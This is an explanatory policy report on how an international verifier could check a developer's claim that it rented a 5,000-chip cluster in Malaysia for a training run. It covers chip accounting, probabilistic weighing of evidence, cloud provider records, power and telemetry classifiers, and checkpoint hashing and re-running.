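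Chip-stock accounts combine a count of chips with an estimate of training FLOP. Chips are separate items, so if an operator declares 5,000 at a site, inspectors should find 5,000, and a missing rack of servers needs an explanation. The FLOP estimate is more like a measurement of bulk material, so a small difference between it and the ledger means little.

Nuclear accountants also compare the sender's figure for a batch with the receiver's measurement, a check defined in the European Nuclear Society's *Shipper receiver difference*. For a rental, the verifier would compare the developer's chip-hours with the provider's. It should also add up the claims of all the cluster's customers. If two developers each say they used all 5,000 chips from July to September, at least one is wrong.

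### How much depends on the training estimate

The rental claim looks very different if the verifier halves or doubles the training FLOP:

| Training FLOP | Chips needed | Shortfall with 6,000 declared | Shortfall after adding 5,000 rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 5,500 | None | None |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 5,000 | About zero |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 22,000 | 16,000 | 11,000 |

If the FLOP figure is halved, there is no gap for a rental to explain. If it is doubled, the Malaysian cluster fills less than a third of the gap. Filling the whole gap would take 23 megawatts of power and about 35 million chip-hours, costing $95–122 million.

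Real estimates are often less certain than this. Epoch AI's narrowest margin, a factor of three either way, would put the number of chips needed between 3,700 and 33,000. With a range that wide, the verifier could not conclude that the example contains a mismatch without better information, such as the amount of training data.

Training with 8-bit numbers could by itself explain the gap. Epoch AI lists the H100's peak in that format as 1,979 trillion operations per second, nearly double the figure in the example. If the developer used that format at the same utilisation, it would have needed only about 5,600 chips.

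A verifier can test the rental claim even when it is unsure about the gap. If the Johor building never held 5,000 H100s, the developer's statement is false however many FLOP the training used.

### Counting by location, owner or user

The 5,000 chips in the example are located in Malaysia, owned by a Singapore company and used by a Chinese developer. The verifier's counting method determines which country's total includes them.

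| Basis | Country credited | How a chip can be missed | How it can be counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | It is in transit on the day of the count | It moves between two countries' counts |
| Owner | Singapore | A joint venture owns it and neither partner lists it | Both partners list it |
| User | China | It is idle, or nobody knows who the customer is | Two companies claim the same work |

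Location is the easiest basis to verify physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay there. But an inspector who counts 5,000 chips in Johor can't tell from the count who used them.

Owners are easier to trace from company accounts. Epoch AI's data on chip owners credits rented chips to the cloud company and does not try to identify their country. Epoch AI warns that several companies may jointly own chips that it attributes to one. Its figures also rely mainly on when chipmakers book their revenue, which can be weeks or months before the chips start work. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Epoch AI's totals for China omit any offshore capacity that Chinese companies rent. Using those totals to judge what a Chinese developer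 could train would therefore leave out the chips in dispute.

Counting chips by user is the most relevant method for a mismatch, but it is hard to define who the user is. For example, cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding the chips used for this could change its figures for the two developers by around 10–25%.

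The user also matters under the US licensing rule of November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power, whether at one data centre or across a linked group. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the example's cluster is more than six times that size. The rule took effect on 19 November, too late for this run, but a similar rental in 2027 should also leave a licence file.

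The worst errors arise when countries count chips on different bases. If Malaysia lists only the chips that Malaysian companies own, while Singapore and China list only the chips on their own territory, nobody lists the 5,000. If Malaysia counts by location and China by user, both list them, and the world total is 5,000 too high. The cluster in Johor that ChinaTalk attributes to ByteDance and Oracle could cause the same errors, since it combines a Malaysian site, a Chinese user and an American cloud company.

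The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by using several bases for declaration. The OPCW's *Article III* requires a state to declare the weapons it owns or possesses and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. The state must separately report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps at a site under foreign control. For those weapons, the host state must arrange for a full declaration or explain why it failed to, according to the OPCW.

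The host state would list every chip on its territory, along with its owner and user. Serial numbers would prevent double counting when a chip appears in two countries' lists. The host state's list has to include rented chips so that it can be used to test the developer's claim. If Malaysia must list all chips and lists no H100s at the Johor site that summer, the developer's claim to have rented them there is in serious doubt. The list couldn't be used this way if Malaysia were allowed to leave out foreign-owned chips, because the H100s could have been there unlisted.

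Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal things that neither set shows alone. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### What each explanation predicts

Undeclared hardware leaves its own traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends searching suppliers' documents for signs of hidden data centres, because these need many specialised parts besides chips. It also suggests using satellite and infrared images and inspecting suspicious sites, including checking for hidden rooms. The table compares those traces with the ones a rental or a mistake should leave.

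| Evidence | Rented overseas capacity | Undeclared hardware at home | Error in the estimate or declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | About 10.8 million chip-hours from July to September | None, or a rental that doesn't fit the run | None needed |
| Payments | $30–38 million at October 2026 prices | Purchases of chips and servers, perhaps through intermediaries | Nothing unusual |
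| Electricity | About 7 megawatts at the Johor site | About 7 megawatts at an undeclared site, or extra load at a declared one | No extra load |
| Chip lists | Malaysia lists the 5,000 chips | No country lists them | A corrected list or estimate closes the gap |
| Specialised parts | Deliveries to the Johor site | Deliveries in China that the declared chips can't explain | Deliveries that fit the corrected list |
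| Inspections in China | Only declared chips | Extra chips, if inspectors find the place | Declared chips, or chips somebody listed wrongly |

Failing to find a covert data centre in China is fairly weak evidence that the compute was rented overseas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that covert data centres will be hard to detect as developers learn to spread training over many sites. A seven-megawatt load would be easy to divide among several buildings.

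### How evidence changes the odds

A piece of evidence favours whichever explanation made it more likely. To put this into numbers, the verifier starts with the odds it would give before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the developer rented ÷ chance of it if the hardware was undeclared)

Suppose the verifier initially thinks a rental is three times as likely as undeclared hardware. It asks the provider for records and gets none. It judges that this would happen 20% of the time if the rental were real, and 95% of the time if the chips were actually in China. The new odds of a rental are 3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.6 to 1. The probability of a rental has fallen from 75% to 39%, so undeclared hardware is now somewhat more likely.

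All these numbers are illustrative, and the starting odds are especially hard to justify. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips used remotely is 2.3 times its estimate for smuggled chips (about 452,000 H100-equivalents). Comparing King's minimum for rentals with Epoch AI's median for smuggling gives a ratio of roughly 1 to 1. Evidence about the particular developer should count for more than either national ratio. If the odds start at 1 to 1, the missing record would lower them to 0.2 to 1.

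If the provider produces a record, the same assumptions give odds of 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 48 to 1, for a rental. Those odds are too high if any rental record counts. Large Chinese developers rent chips for many purposes, so a developer might well have a genuine contract in Malaysia while hiding other chips at home. If the chance of finding some record in that case is 40%, the odds rise only to 6 to 1. The record becomes strong evidence when its size, dates and use match the training run.

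### True rentals without records

The weakest number in the calculation is the 20% chance that a real rental leaves no record. A provider may have deleted its logs on schedule or gone out of business. It may have sold the capacity through a reseller and never known the final customer, or local law may stop it from answering. If half of real rentals leave no record, the odds after finding none are still 1.6 to 1 in favour of a rental. The odds are even at about 32%, and nobody has the data to tell whether the real rate is above or below that.

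A cloud provider's refusal to answer is much weaker evidence against a rental claim than a search that finds nothing. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Providers routinely keep quiet about their customers, so they are almost as likely to refuse if the rental is real as if it isn't.

The verifier also has to avoid counting the same missing evidence twice. If it multiplied the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95 once for missing usage logs and again for a missing invoice, they would fall to 0.13 to 1. But a bankrupt provider may have lost both together, in which case the second absence adds almost no information.

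A missing record also makes an error in the estimate more likely. Suppose the verifier starts with weights of 3 for a rental, 1 for undeclared hardware and 1 for an error, and an error is just as likely as undeclared hardware to leave no rental record. After the failed search, the probability is 24% for a rental and 38% for each of the other two explanations. The verifier therefore has good reason to recheck its estimate before accusing anyone.

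The best remedy is to require records in advance. If developers and providers had to keep them for several years, a real rental might lack them only 5% of the time, and a failed search would cut the odds that the rental was real from the original 3 to 1 to about 0.16 to 1. Older rentals would need more lenient treatment. The OPCW makes such an allowance for chemical weapons transfers between 1946 and 1970. A state that no longer has some of the information declares what it still has and explains why it can't provide the rest.

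### Rentals that fill only part of the gap

The odds above treat rental and undeclared hardware as alternatives, but a developer may have used both. The verifier should therefore credit only the chip-hours it can confirm, then examine the remaining gap. Suppose the provider's records show 2,500 chips rented for the full 90 days. The ledger then rises to 8,500 chips, compared with an estimated need of 11,000. The remaining gap could be explained if that estimate was about 29% too high, so the verifier has little basis for alleging hidden chips.

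Under the doubled estimate, however, another 11,000 chips are missing even if the provider confirms all 5,000. A developer with something to hide might readily prove the smaller rental, hoping that the verifier stops there. The verifier should ask for a second declaration covering the remainder, with its own site and dates.

Rented chips that did no training can also explain part of the shortfall. If 2,000 of the 6,000 chips in China normally answered users' requests, the developer could have moved that work to rented chips abroad and trained on all 6,000. The verifier should then leave the rented chips out of the training total, and the developer would still be 5,000 chips short.

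## The records a cloud provider holds and what each one shows

Cloud providers keep detailed records to bill customers, fix faults and catch fraud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that governments could use such records to oversee AI development. They proposed that US providers identify every customer who rents enough computing power to train a leading model, keep records on these customers and report the risky ones. Banks call identity checks of this kind "know your customer", or KYC. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, set out what providers already collect, drawing partly on six interviews with commercial providers.

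Both papers are mainly about customers who use more compute than they admit. A developer with undeclared chips at home instead wants the records to overstate its rental, or to show one that never happened. A log that customers can't alter offers little protection if the provider is willing to falsify it. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that providers with close financial ties to a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting.

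In the worked example, a Chinese developer says its Kuala Lumpur subsidiary rented 5,000 H100s in Johor from a Singapore company between 1 July and 28 September 2026.

### Contracts, invoices and allocation records

The contract sets out what the provider promised, including the type and number of chips, the dates and the price. The invoice shows what the provider charged. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes a common pricing model in which customers pay for each chip-hour, with separate charges for storage and network use. The verifier can read the chip-hours from such an invoice. But a customer who reserves a cluster usually pays for the whole period, so the invoice could show 5,000 chips for 90 days even if some of them stood idle.

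The verifier can use the chip-hours on the bill to calculate a limit on training compute, but the bill doesn't show whether the customer trained anything. At an H100's peak speed, 10.8 million chip-hours would supply 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a more realistic 30–50% utilisation, they would supply 1.2–1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the 1.4 × 10²⁵ missing in the example.

An allocation record is more specific because it links the customer to particular machines at particular times. It should include the chips' serial numbers. If the provider logs only server names, the verifier also needs the inventory that matches those names to serial numbers. The verifier can then check that no chip appears in two customers' allocations or on China's declaration. If 1,000 of the Johor serial numbers were also among the 6,000 chips China declared, the developer would have counted those chips twice.

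The list should change slightly during a real rental. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that operators replace roughly nine of every 2,000 advanced chips a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a cluster of 5,000 chips would need five or six replacements in 90 days. A list with no replacements would be unusual, but it wouldn't prove anything.

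Avellar and Grunewald also propose regular audits of these records. Twice a year, a provider would add up each customer's computing jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed and report the FLOP. They think the audits could start within about a year, but rate their effectiveness only "medium" because a sophisticated customer could evade them.

### Identity and ownership records

A provider's basic customer file contains names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that customers can fake much of this. Egan and Heim would require a fuller file for the largest customers, including proof of incorporation, a list of directors, the purpose of the rental and the names of the "beneficial owners", the individuals who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers.

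Even an honest list of beneficial owners may omit the developer. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC*, a form for buyers of high-performance computing, covers "anyone holding 25% or more", but a company with many shareholders may have no individual who owns that much. The verifier needs to know the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. The US rule of November 2026 uses the same test. Directors' names can't replace this information, because the company that flew its data to Malaysia had rented through a firm with Malaysian directors.

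Avellar and Grunewald suggest collecting the names of parent companies and the size of each shareholding, then using commercial software to search corporate filings for hidden links. The software will miss owners who aren't in its data. The check also shows ownership only on the day it is done. To test a past rental, the verifier needs filings from before or during the rental, because a developer could later buy a company that had rented chips for somebody else and claim the rental as its own.

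How carefully providers fill in these files depends on whether anyone checks them. Egan and Heim give the example of the rule that first required US banks to report large transactions. Regulators did not enforce it from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Job-scheduler logs and chip telemetry

A job scheduler is software that decides which servers run each job. Its log typically lists when each job started and ended, how many servers it used and which account submitted it. A single job that occupied 625 eight-chip servers for several weeks would fit a large training run much better than thousands of short jobs would. However, the log doesn't show what the job calculated, and the job's name may be misleading because the customer chooses it.

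Telemetry consists of readings from the chips. The Nvidia Management Library, Nvidia's monitoring software, can supply nine of these every second without slowing the chip's work. They cover chip and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings could reveal training. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It was right 98.2% of the time, but mistook about 3% of non-training work for training.

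They also devised 20 families of tricks for disguising training, and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the other 19. It detected at least 90% of the disguised training in 15 families, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was 43–87%.

These results are a limited guide to a 5,000-chip cluster. The largest servers in the test had eight chips, and the runs averaged about five chip-minutes each. All the tricks were also meant to disguise training. A developer making a false rental claim would want idle chips to look busy, and the experiment did not test that.

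The volume of data is another problem, because nine readings a second from 5,000 chips come to about 350 billion over 90 days. A provider may therefore store only averages or delete the readings early. More detailed monitoring during the run is impractical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method using Nvidia's Nsight Compute, a tool for finding faults in programs, that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

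### Network, login and storage records

Providers measure the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes charge for it. If the developer's chips in Johor and China worked on the pretraining at the same time, the network records should show steady traffic between the sites. Very little traffic would contradict the claim that both sites were used at once, but it would be normal if the whole run took place in Johor.

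Network records can also miss the training data, as they would have missed the hard drives that engineers carried to Malaysia in suitcases.

Account-activity logs list actions such as creating a server or changing who may use it. The big clouds publish how long they keep these logs. According to *How CloudTrail works*, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, shows customers the last 90 days of events by default. If the example's cluster were on AWS and the verifier asked on 15 October, the entries for 1–16 July would be gone, and the rest would disappear by the end of December. A customer can save events in a separate AWS store for up to ten years. Google Cloud keeps its administrative audit logs for 400 days and does not let customers shorten the period, so its earliest entries for the same run would last until August 2027.

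A login from the developer's offices in China would support the claim. The lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since engineers can connect through another country or travel to the site.

Storage bills show how much space the customer used and when. Large training runs normally save copies of the unfinished model at intervals, so the amount of stored data should change as the work proceeds. But a developer may not need to rent separate storage, because the data may fit on the servers' own drives. In the suitcase case, the 80 terabytes of data would take up only about 270 gigabytes per server if spread evenly over the roughly 300 servers.

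### Electricity records

If the 5,000 chips and their surrounding computing equipment ran at the 7.3 megawatts estimated earlier, they would use 15.7 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Cooling and other overheads would bring the total to 17–27 gigawatt-hours. Ordinary monthly electricity bills can show whether a site used that much, but not what it used the power for. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power, so the verifier needs other evidence to tell them from AI training.

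Meters that take readings more often may reveal more. In most large training runs, the chips calculate, exchange results and start again together, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) introduces a method for following this rhythm even when its speed drifts. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs that the operator had declared as inference, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

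They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

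The power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs testing at real data centres. It also can't help with a past rental unless a fast enough meter was already in place, because a monthly total doesn't preserve changes that happen within a second.

### Records that survive a bare-metal rental

In a bare-metal rental, the customer installs the operating system and usually runs the job scheduler. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the host machine's operating system, so a bare-metal customer is closer to the other type of evader they consider, the hardware operator. For that type, their results depend on special protections against tampering with the readings.

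Current chips lack such protections. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that the H100 has no built-in sealed log. A bare-metal customer has that control, so a verifier should treat telemetry from the customer as part of the customer's own claim.

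The provider still knows which servers it handed over, and can measure their power use and network traffic from outside.

| Record | Usual creator | How long it usually lasts | In a bare-metal rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Provider and customer | Several years, for tax and accounts | Survive |
| Identity and ownership file | Provider or reseller | Depends on company policy and local law | Survives |
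| Allocation record | Provider | No common period | Survives for whole servers |
| Job-scheduler log | Whoever runs the scheduler | Chosen by that company | Usually only the customer has it |
| Chip telemetry | Provider or customer | No common period; often only averages may remain | The customer can block or forge it |
| Account activity | Provider | 90 days by default at AWS, 400 days at Google Cloud | Covers the account, but not logins inside the servers |
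| Network volumes | Provider and network carrier | Totals last as long as the bills; details may go sooner | Survive |
| Storage use | Storage provider | Totals last as long as the bills | Survives only for storage outside the rented servers |
| Site electricity | Electricity company and landlord | Totals last as long as the bills | Survives |

The loss of detail is a bigger problem for finding out what the customer did with the chips than for confirming the rental. Bills, allocation records and electricity readings can still show that a customer had 5,000 working chips.

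### Resellers

The developer may rent the chips through a chain of companies. Suppose the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur bought its computing time from a reseller, which had bought it from the Singapore provider. The reseller knows its customer's name and payments but may never see the servers. The provider knows which chips ran and how much power they drew, but its customer file lists only the reseller. If the verifier asks about the Chinese developer, the provider may truthfully answer that it has no such customer.

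Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate the companies to which their customers sublet compute. The US Commerce Department went further in a rule it proposed in early 2024. As *Governing Through the Cloud* describes it, the rule would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own customer identification programmes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes linking logs of compute access to verified identities, which would also help here.

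Without such a system, the verifier has to join the records by hand. It can start with the subsidiary's contract, find the order that the reseller placed with the provider, and then find the chips that the provider allocated to that order. The dates and quantities should match at every step. If the reseller pooled its capacity and moved customers between servers, the provider's log will identify only the reseller's account, and the verifier will also need the reseller's allocation record.

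The verifier should also ask for the reseller's sales to its other customers. A reseller that bought 10.8 million chip-hours and sold 7 million to other customers had only 3.8 million left for the developer, enough to run about 1,760 chips for 90 days.

A developer can also rent from several providers at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers could be acting together. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect such coordination, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. A developer that claims to rent compute can make verification easier by naming every provider, but the verifier must still check that two contracts don't refer to the same chips.

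### Comparing records from different holders

The provider produces the contract, invoice and allocation record, so it proves little that they match if the provider is dishonest. Other businesses keep records of the same rental for their own reasons.

| Record holder | What it has | What a genuine rental should show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments to and from the provider | About $30 million in rent, which the provider did not send back |
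| Landlord | Lease, floor plan and power contract | Space for 625 servers and 8–12 megawatts for this customer |
| Electricity company | Meter readings | At least 17 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days |
| Network carrier | Capacity and traffic on the site's connections | Enough traffic with China for the two sites to have trained together |
| Chip or server seller | Orders, serial numbers and delivery dates | 5,000 H100s that arrived before 1 July |

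These records help detect different kinds of false claim. If the provider invoiced for 5,000 chips but had only 2,000, the payment might look normal. However, the seller's delivery list would be 3,000 chips short, and the computing equipment would have used only about 6.3 gigawatt-hours.

A duplicated rental is harder to catch this way, because all 5,000 chips exist and use the expected power. Only adding up all the customers' claimed chip-hours would expose it.

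If the rental is entirely made up, several records should be missing or contradictory. The landlord may have leased no space to the provider, or the electricity company may have supplied too little power. A bank transfer alone is weak evidence of a rental, because a payment with the right reference could be for something else.

The chip seller's records can be hard to assemble. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors supplying a much more scattered network of small resellers. US export filings can help, but they record total shipments rather than what a site holds today, and the public can't see them. Chips may also have changed hands several times. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, purchase records should still offer some protection against secret state projects, since even classified programmes will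 probably have bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents alone as "low", because a moderately well-resourced company can forge them. A false claim is harder to sustain if records from a bank, a landlord and an electricity company all have to match it. The verifier should find out who owns these companies, because records from a landlord and a provider with the same parent company don't count as independent.

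### The smallest set of records for the 5,000 chips

Five records would be enough to confirm the rental in the example. If any one of them were missing, a particular kind of false claim would still be possible.

| Record | What it must show | What could be false without it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation record for the whole cluster | The subsidiary, and nobody else, had 5,000 listed chips from 1 July to 28 September | The provider rented the same chips to someone else |
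| Contracts and ownership filings from the time | An unbroken chain from the cluster to the developer | The customer had no connection with the developer |
| Bank records | The subsidiary or its parent paid roughly the expected rent, and the provider kept it | The provider put the subsidiary's name on another customer's rental |
| Seller's delivery list | The same serial numbers belong to H100s that arrived before the run | The chips were fewer, slower or not there yet |
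| Electricity readings for the hall | The computing equipment used about 15.7 gigawatt-hours | The chips were idle or not installed |

If a reseller was involved, the chain must include its contracts and allocation record. The electricity figure needs some tolerance, since chips draw less power when they pause for faults or wait for data. If the hall has no meter of its own, readings from individual server racks would do, but a reading for a large shared campus would not.

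The set leaves out scheduler logs, telemetry, and login and storage records. These would help show whether the chips trained this particular model, but the rental can be real even without those records.

Refuting the claim takes fewer records, because one reliable contradiction is enough. The simplest would be an electricity meter reading for the entire Johor building and evidence that the building had no other source of power. If the building used 5 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days, its average load was 2.3 megawatts, less than a third of what 5,000 busy chips and their equipment need.

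On a campus too large for that test, the verifier could use the named cluster's complete allocation record and the bank records of the cluster's other customers. If those customers paid for all 5,000 chips throughout the same 90 days, the developer could not have had them. The verifier should first ask whether the developer named the wrong building or dates by mistake. If the developer corrects them, the new claim has to pass the same checks.

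## Tying a rented cluster to a particular model

Even if all five records confirm that the developer rented the 5,000 chips in Johor and kept them busy, the chips may have contributed nothing to the model it released in October. The developer could have used them that summer to answer users' requests or train something else. A developer could also cite the same rental to explain shortfalls for two different models.

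A verifier can sometimes detect a developer using the same rental to explain two models' compute gaps by adding up the compute. At peak speed the chips could do 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and the October model needs 1.4 × 10²⁵ of that. If the developer also used the rental to explain a gap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a second model, the chips would have had to average 62% of their peak, well above the usual 30–50%. But the verifier can only check this if it knows about both claims.

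### How training differs from inference

In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each of its parameters, or weights, should change (the backward pass), and then change them (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

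| Signal | Large training run | Answering users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rises and falls about once a second, dropping by around 30% while chips exchange results | Varies with the requests, usually without a steady rhythm |
| Utilisation | High and steady for weeks | Follows demand, but can be just as high on a busy service |
| Traffic between chips | Regular bursts across the whole cluster | Lighter, and mostly among the chips that run one copy of the model |

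The most recent experiment used the power signal alone. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the operator's declared work, inference and idling, with no examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

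The reference recording is the weak point, because an operator who secretly trains while the verifier is recording can make the detector accept training. In one test, 90 seconds of training mixed into about 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training and caused no false alarms that might have warned the verifier.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) took the more common approach of training a classifier on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces from an H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its examples. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training, probably because memory speed limits the chip during that phase and it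 draws less power.

They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, without having been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Detection fell to 48–88% for this disguise, but rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the optimiser update.

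Both experiments used a single chip. On the larger servers that Rahman and Tajdari tested, the traffic between chips also revealed training. They tried four ways of disguising multi-chip training, and their classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in each case. The classifier had learned to recognise the bursts of traffic in which chips gather and redistribute parts of the model.

As in the telemetry tests, the disguises in these experiments were meant to hide training, not fake it. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied data-centre power meters, left out operators who imitate the rhythm of training, because someone hiding training would gain nothing from doing so. They also warn that honest inference in large batches may have a similar rhythm.

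The developer may not need to imitate training. It could pass every test by training an old or worthless model on the rented chips, because a classifier identifies the type of work and not which model is being trained.

Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the computing in that stage of training is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that classifiers may become less reliable as the two converge.

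Power readings are an even poorer guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how the energy Nvidia's A100 uses per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and the values the chip multiplies. In the worst case, a verifier could not use the readings to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.) If the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and under the paper's tightest assumptions, the figure fell to 5.9%, which for the Johor cluster would be the work of about 300 chips.

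### How to bind a run to its weights

Re-running is also the main way to check which model came out of a training run. It relies on checkpoints and hashes.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore send the verifier a checkpoint's hash without revealing the checkpoint, and can't later swap in a different checkpoint.

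Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these tools to enforce rules on large training runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out much of the detail. Combined, their ideas give a procedure like this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of training data. It combines these hashes with a short number of its choice to produce a "seed".
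2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. The developer sends the verifier hashes of the data and the settings.
3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends the hash of each one straight away.
4. After training, it hands over a transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints. The verifier checks that they match the hashes and that the seed gives the stated starting weights and data order.
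5. The verifier picks some segments between checkpoints at random. It starts from the first checkpoint of each, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The seed prevents two known tricks. Without it, a developer could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or design data that steers a false run towards that model. With the seed, changing a single item reshuffles the order of all the data.

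The re-running in step 5 is essential. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger built from linked hashes, and acknowledges that checking the ledger shows only that the records are intact. A developer could still submit valid hashes of checkpoints it had made up.

Choi and colleagues also found a way to screen every segment using little computing. A language model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show a small jump in performance on the data listed immediately before it. Checkpoints that a developer invents, or makes by averaging two real ones, lack this pattern. The test also exposes "gluing", in which a developer joins the start of one run to the end of another. Testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

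The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and the pattern was clearer in larger models with up to a billion. The screening could not detect extra data that the developer had left off the list. Re-running the affected segment detected it, even when it made up only 5% of the segment's data and came from a different source. A modest addition to just a few segments could still go undetected, because the verifier might never re-run them.

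The scheme works poorly for reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash the data in advance. A verifier could apply the scheme to pretraining, the stage in the worked example, but would need another method for a long reinforcement-learning stage.

### The cost of re-running

The number of segments to re-run depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, then:

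chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A verifier who checks five segments has a 97% chance of catching a run that is half false, but needs to check 29 for a 95% chance of catching one that is 10% false. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) derived the formula behind these figures in *SciCheck* and found that it roughly matched their experiments. The formula holds only if the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose.

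Suppose the developer in the example saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Re-running 29 segments would take 2.9% of the original computing, or about 690,000 chip-hours. That would cost $1.9 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour and take four weeks on 1,000 H100s. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut the computing to a tenth, but the developer would have to store them, and Shavit expects each checkpoint of a large model to take up terabytes.

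Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by letting the developer commit to many checkpoints with one combined hash, then delete those the verifier does not select. Their full method also includes a statistical check, for which the verifier trains a reference model. With this check, the total computation is 1.5–2.3 times that of one complete training run, which is manageable for their test models of 100,000–500,000 parameters but far too much for a frontier model.

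A verifier could also have the developer do most of the computation. *Verde* (2025) is a method for settling disputes between parties that ran the same training program. The parties re-run the first segment on which they disagree, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they reach a single training step, which a referee can check. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they re-run about 1% of the training. Choi and colleagues suggest that a verifier and a developer could narrow down a segment in a similar way.

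### Why the results never match exactly

An honest re-run will still give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different results on different chips, or on the same chip if the software schedules the work differently. These small differences grow as training continues, so two full runs from the same seed drift apart.

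Verifiers therefore re-run short segments and accept a small difference. Choi and colleagues use this measure:

relative error = distance between the re-run and reported weights ÷ average distance that the weights moved in the two versions of the segment

The verifier sets the limit by re-running honest segments several times. If the limit is too strict, the verifier will reject honest developers, and if it is too loose, the verifier will miss small additions of data. Developers can make results more repeatable by switching off the chip features that cause the variation, or by rounding intermediate results, but both change how they train. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the run, which could be difficult if the developer used unusual chips.

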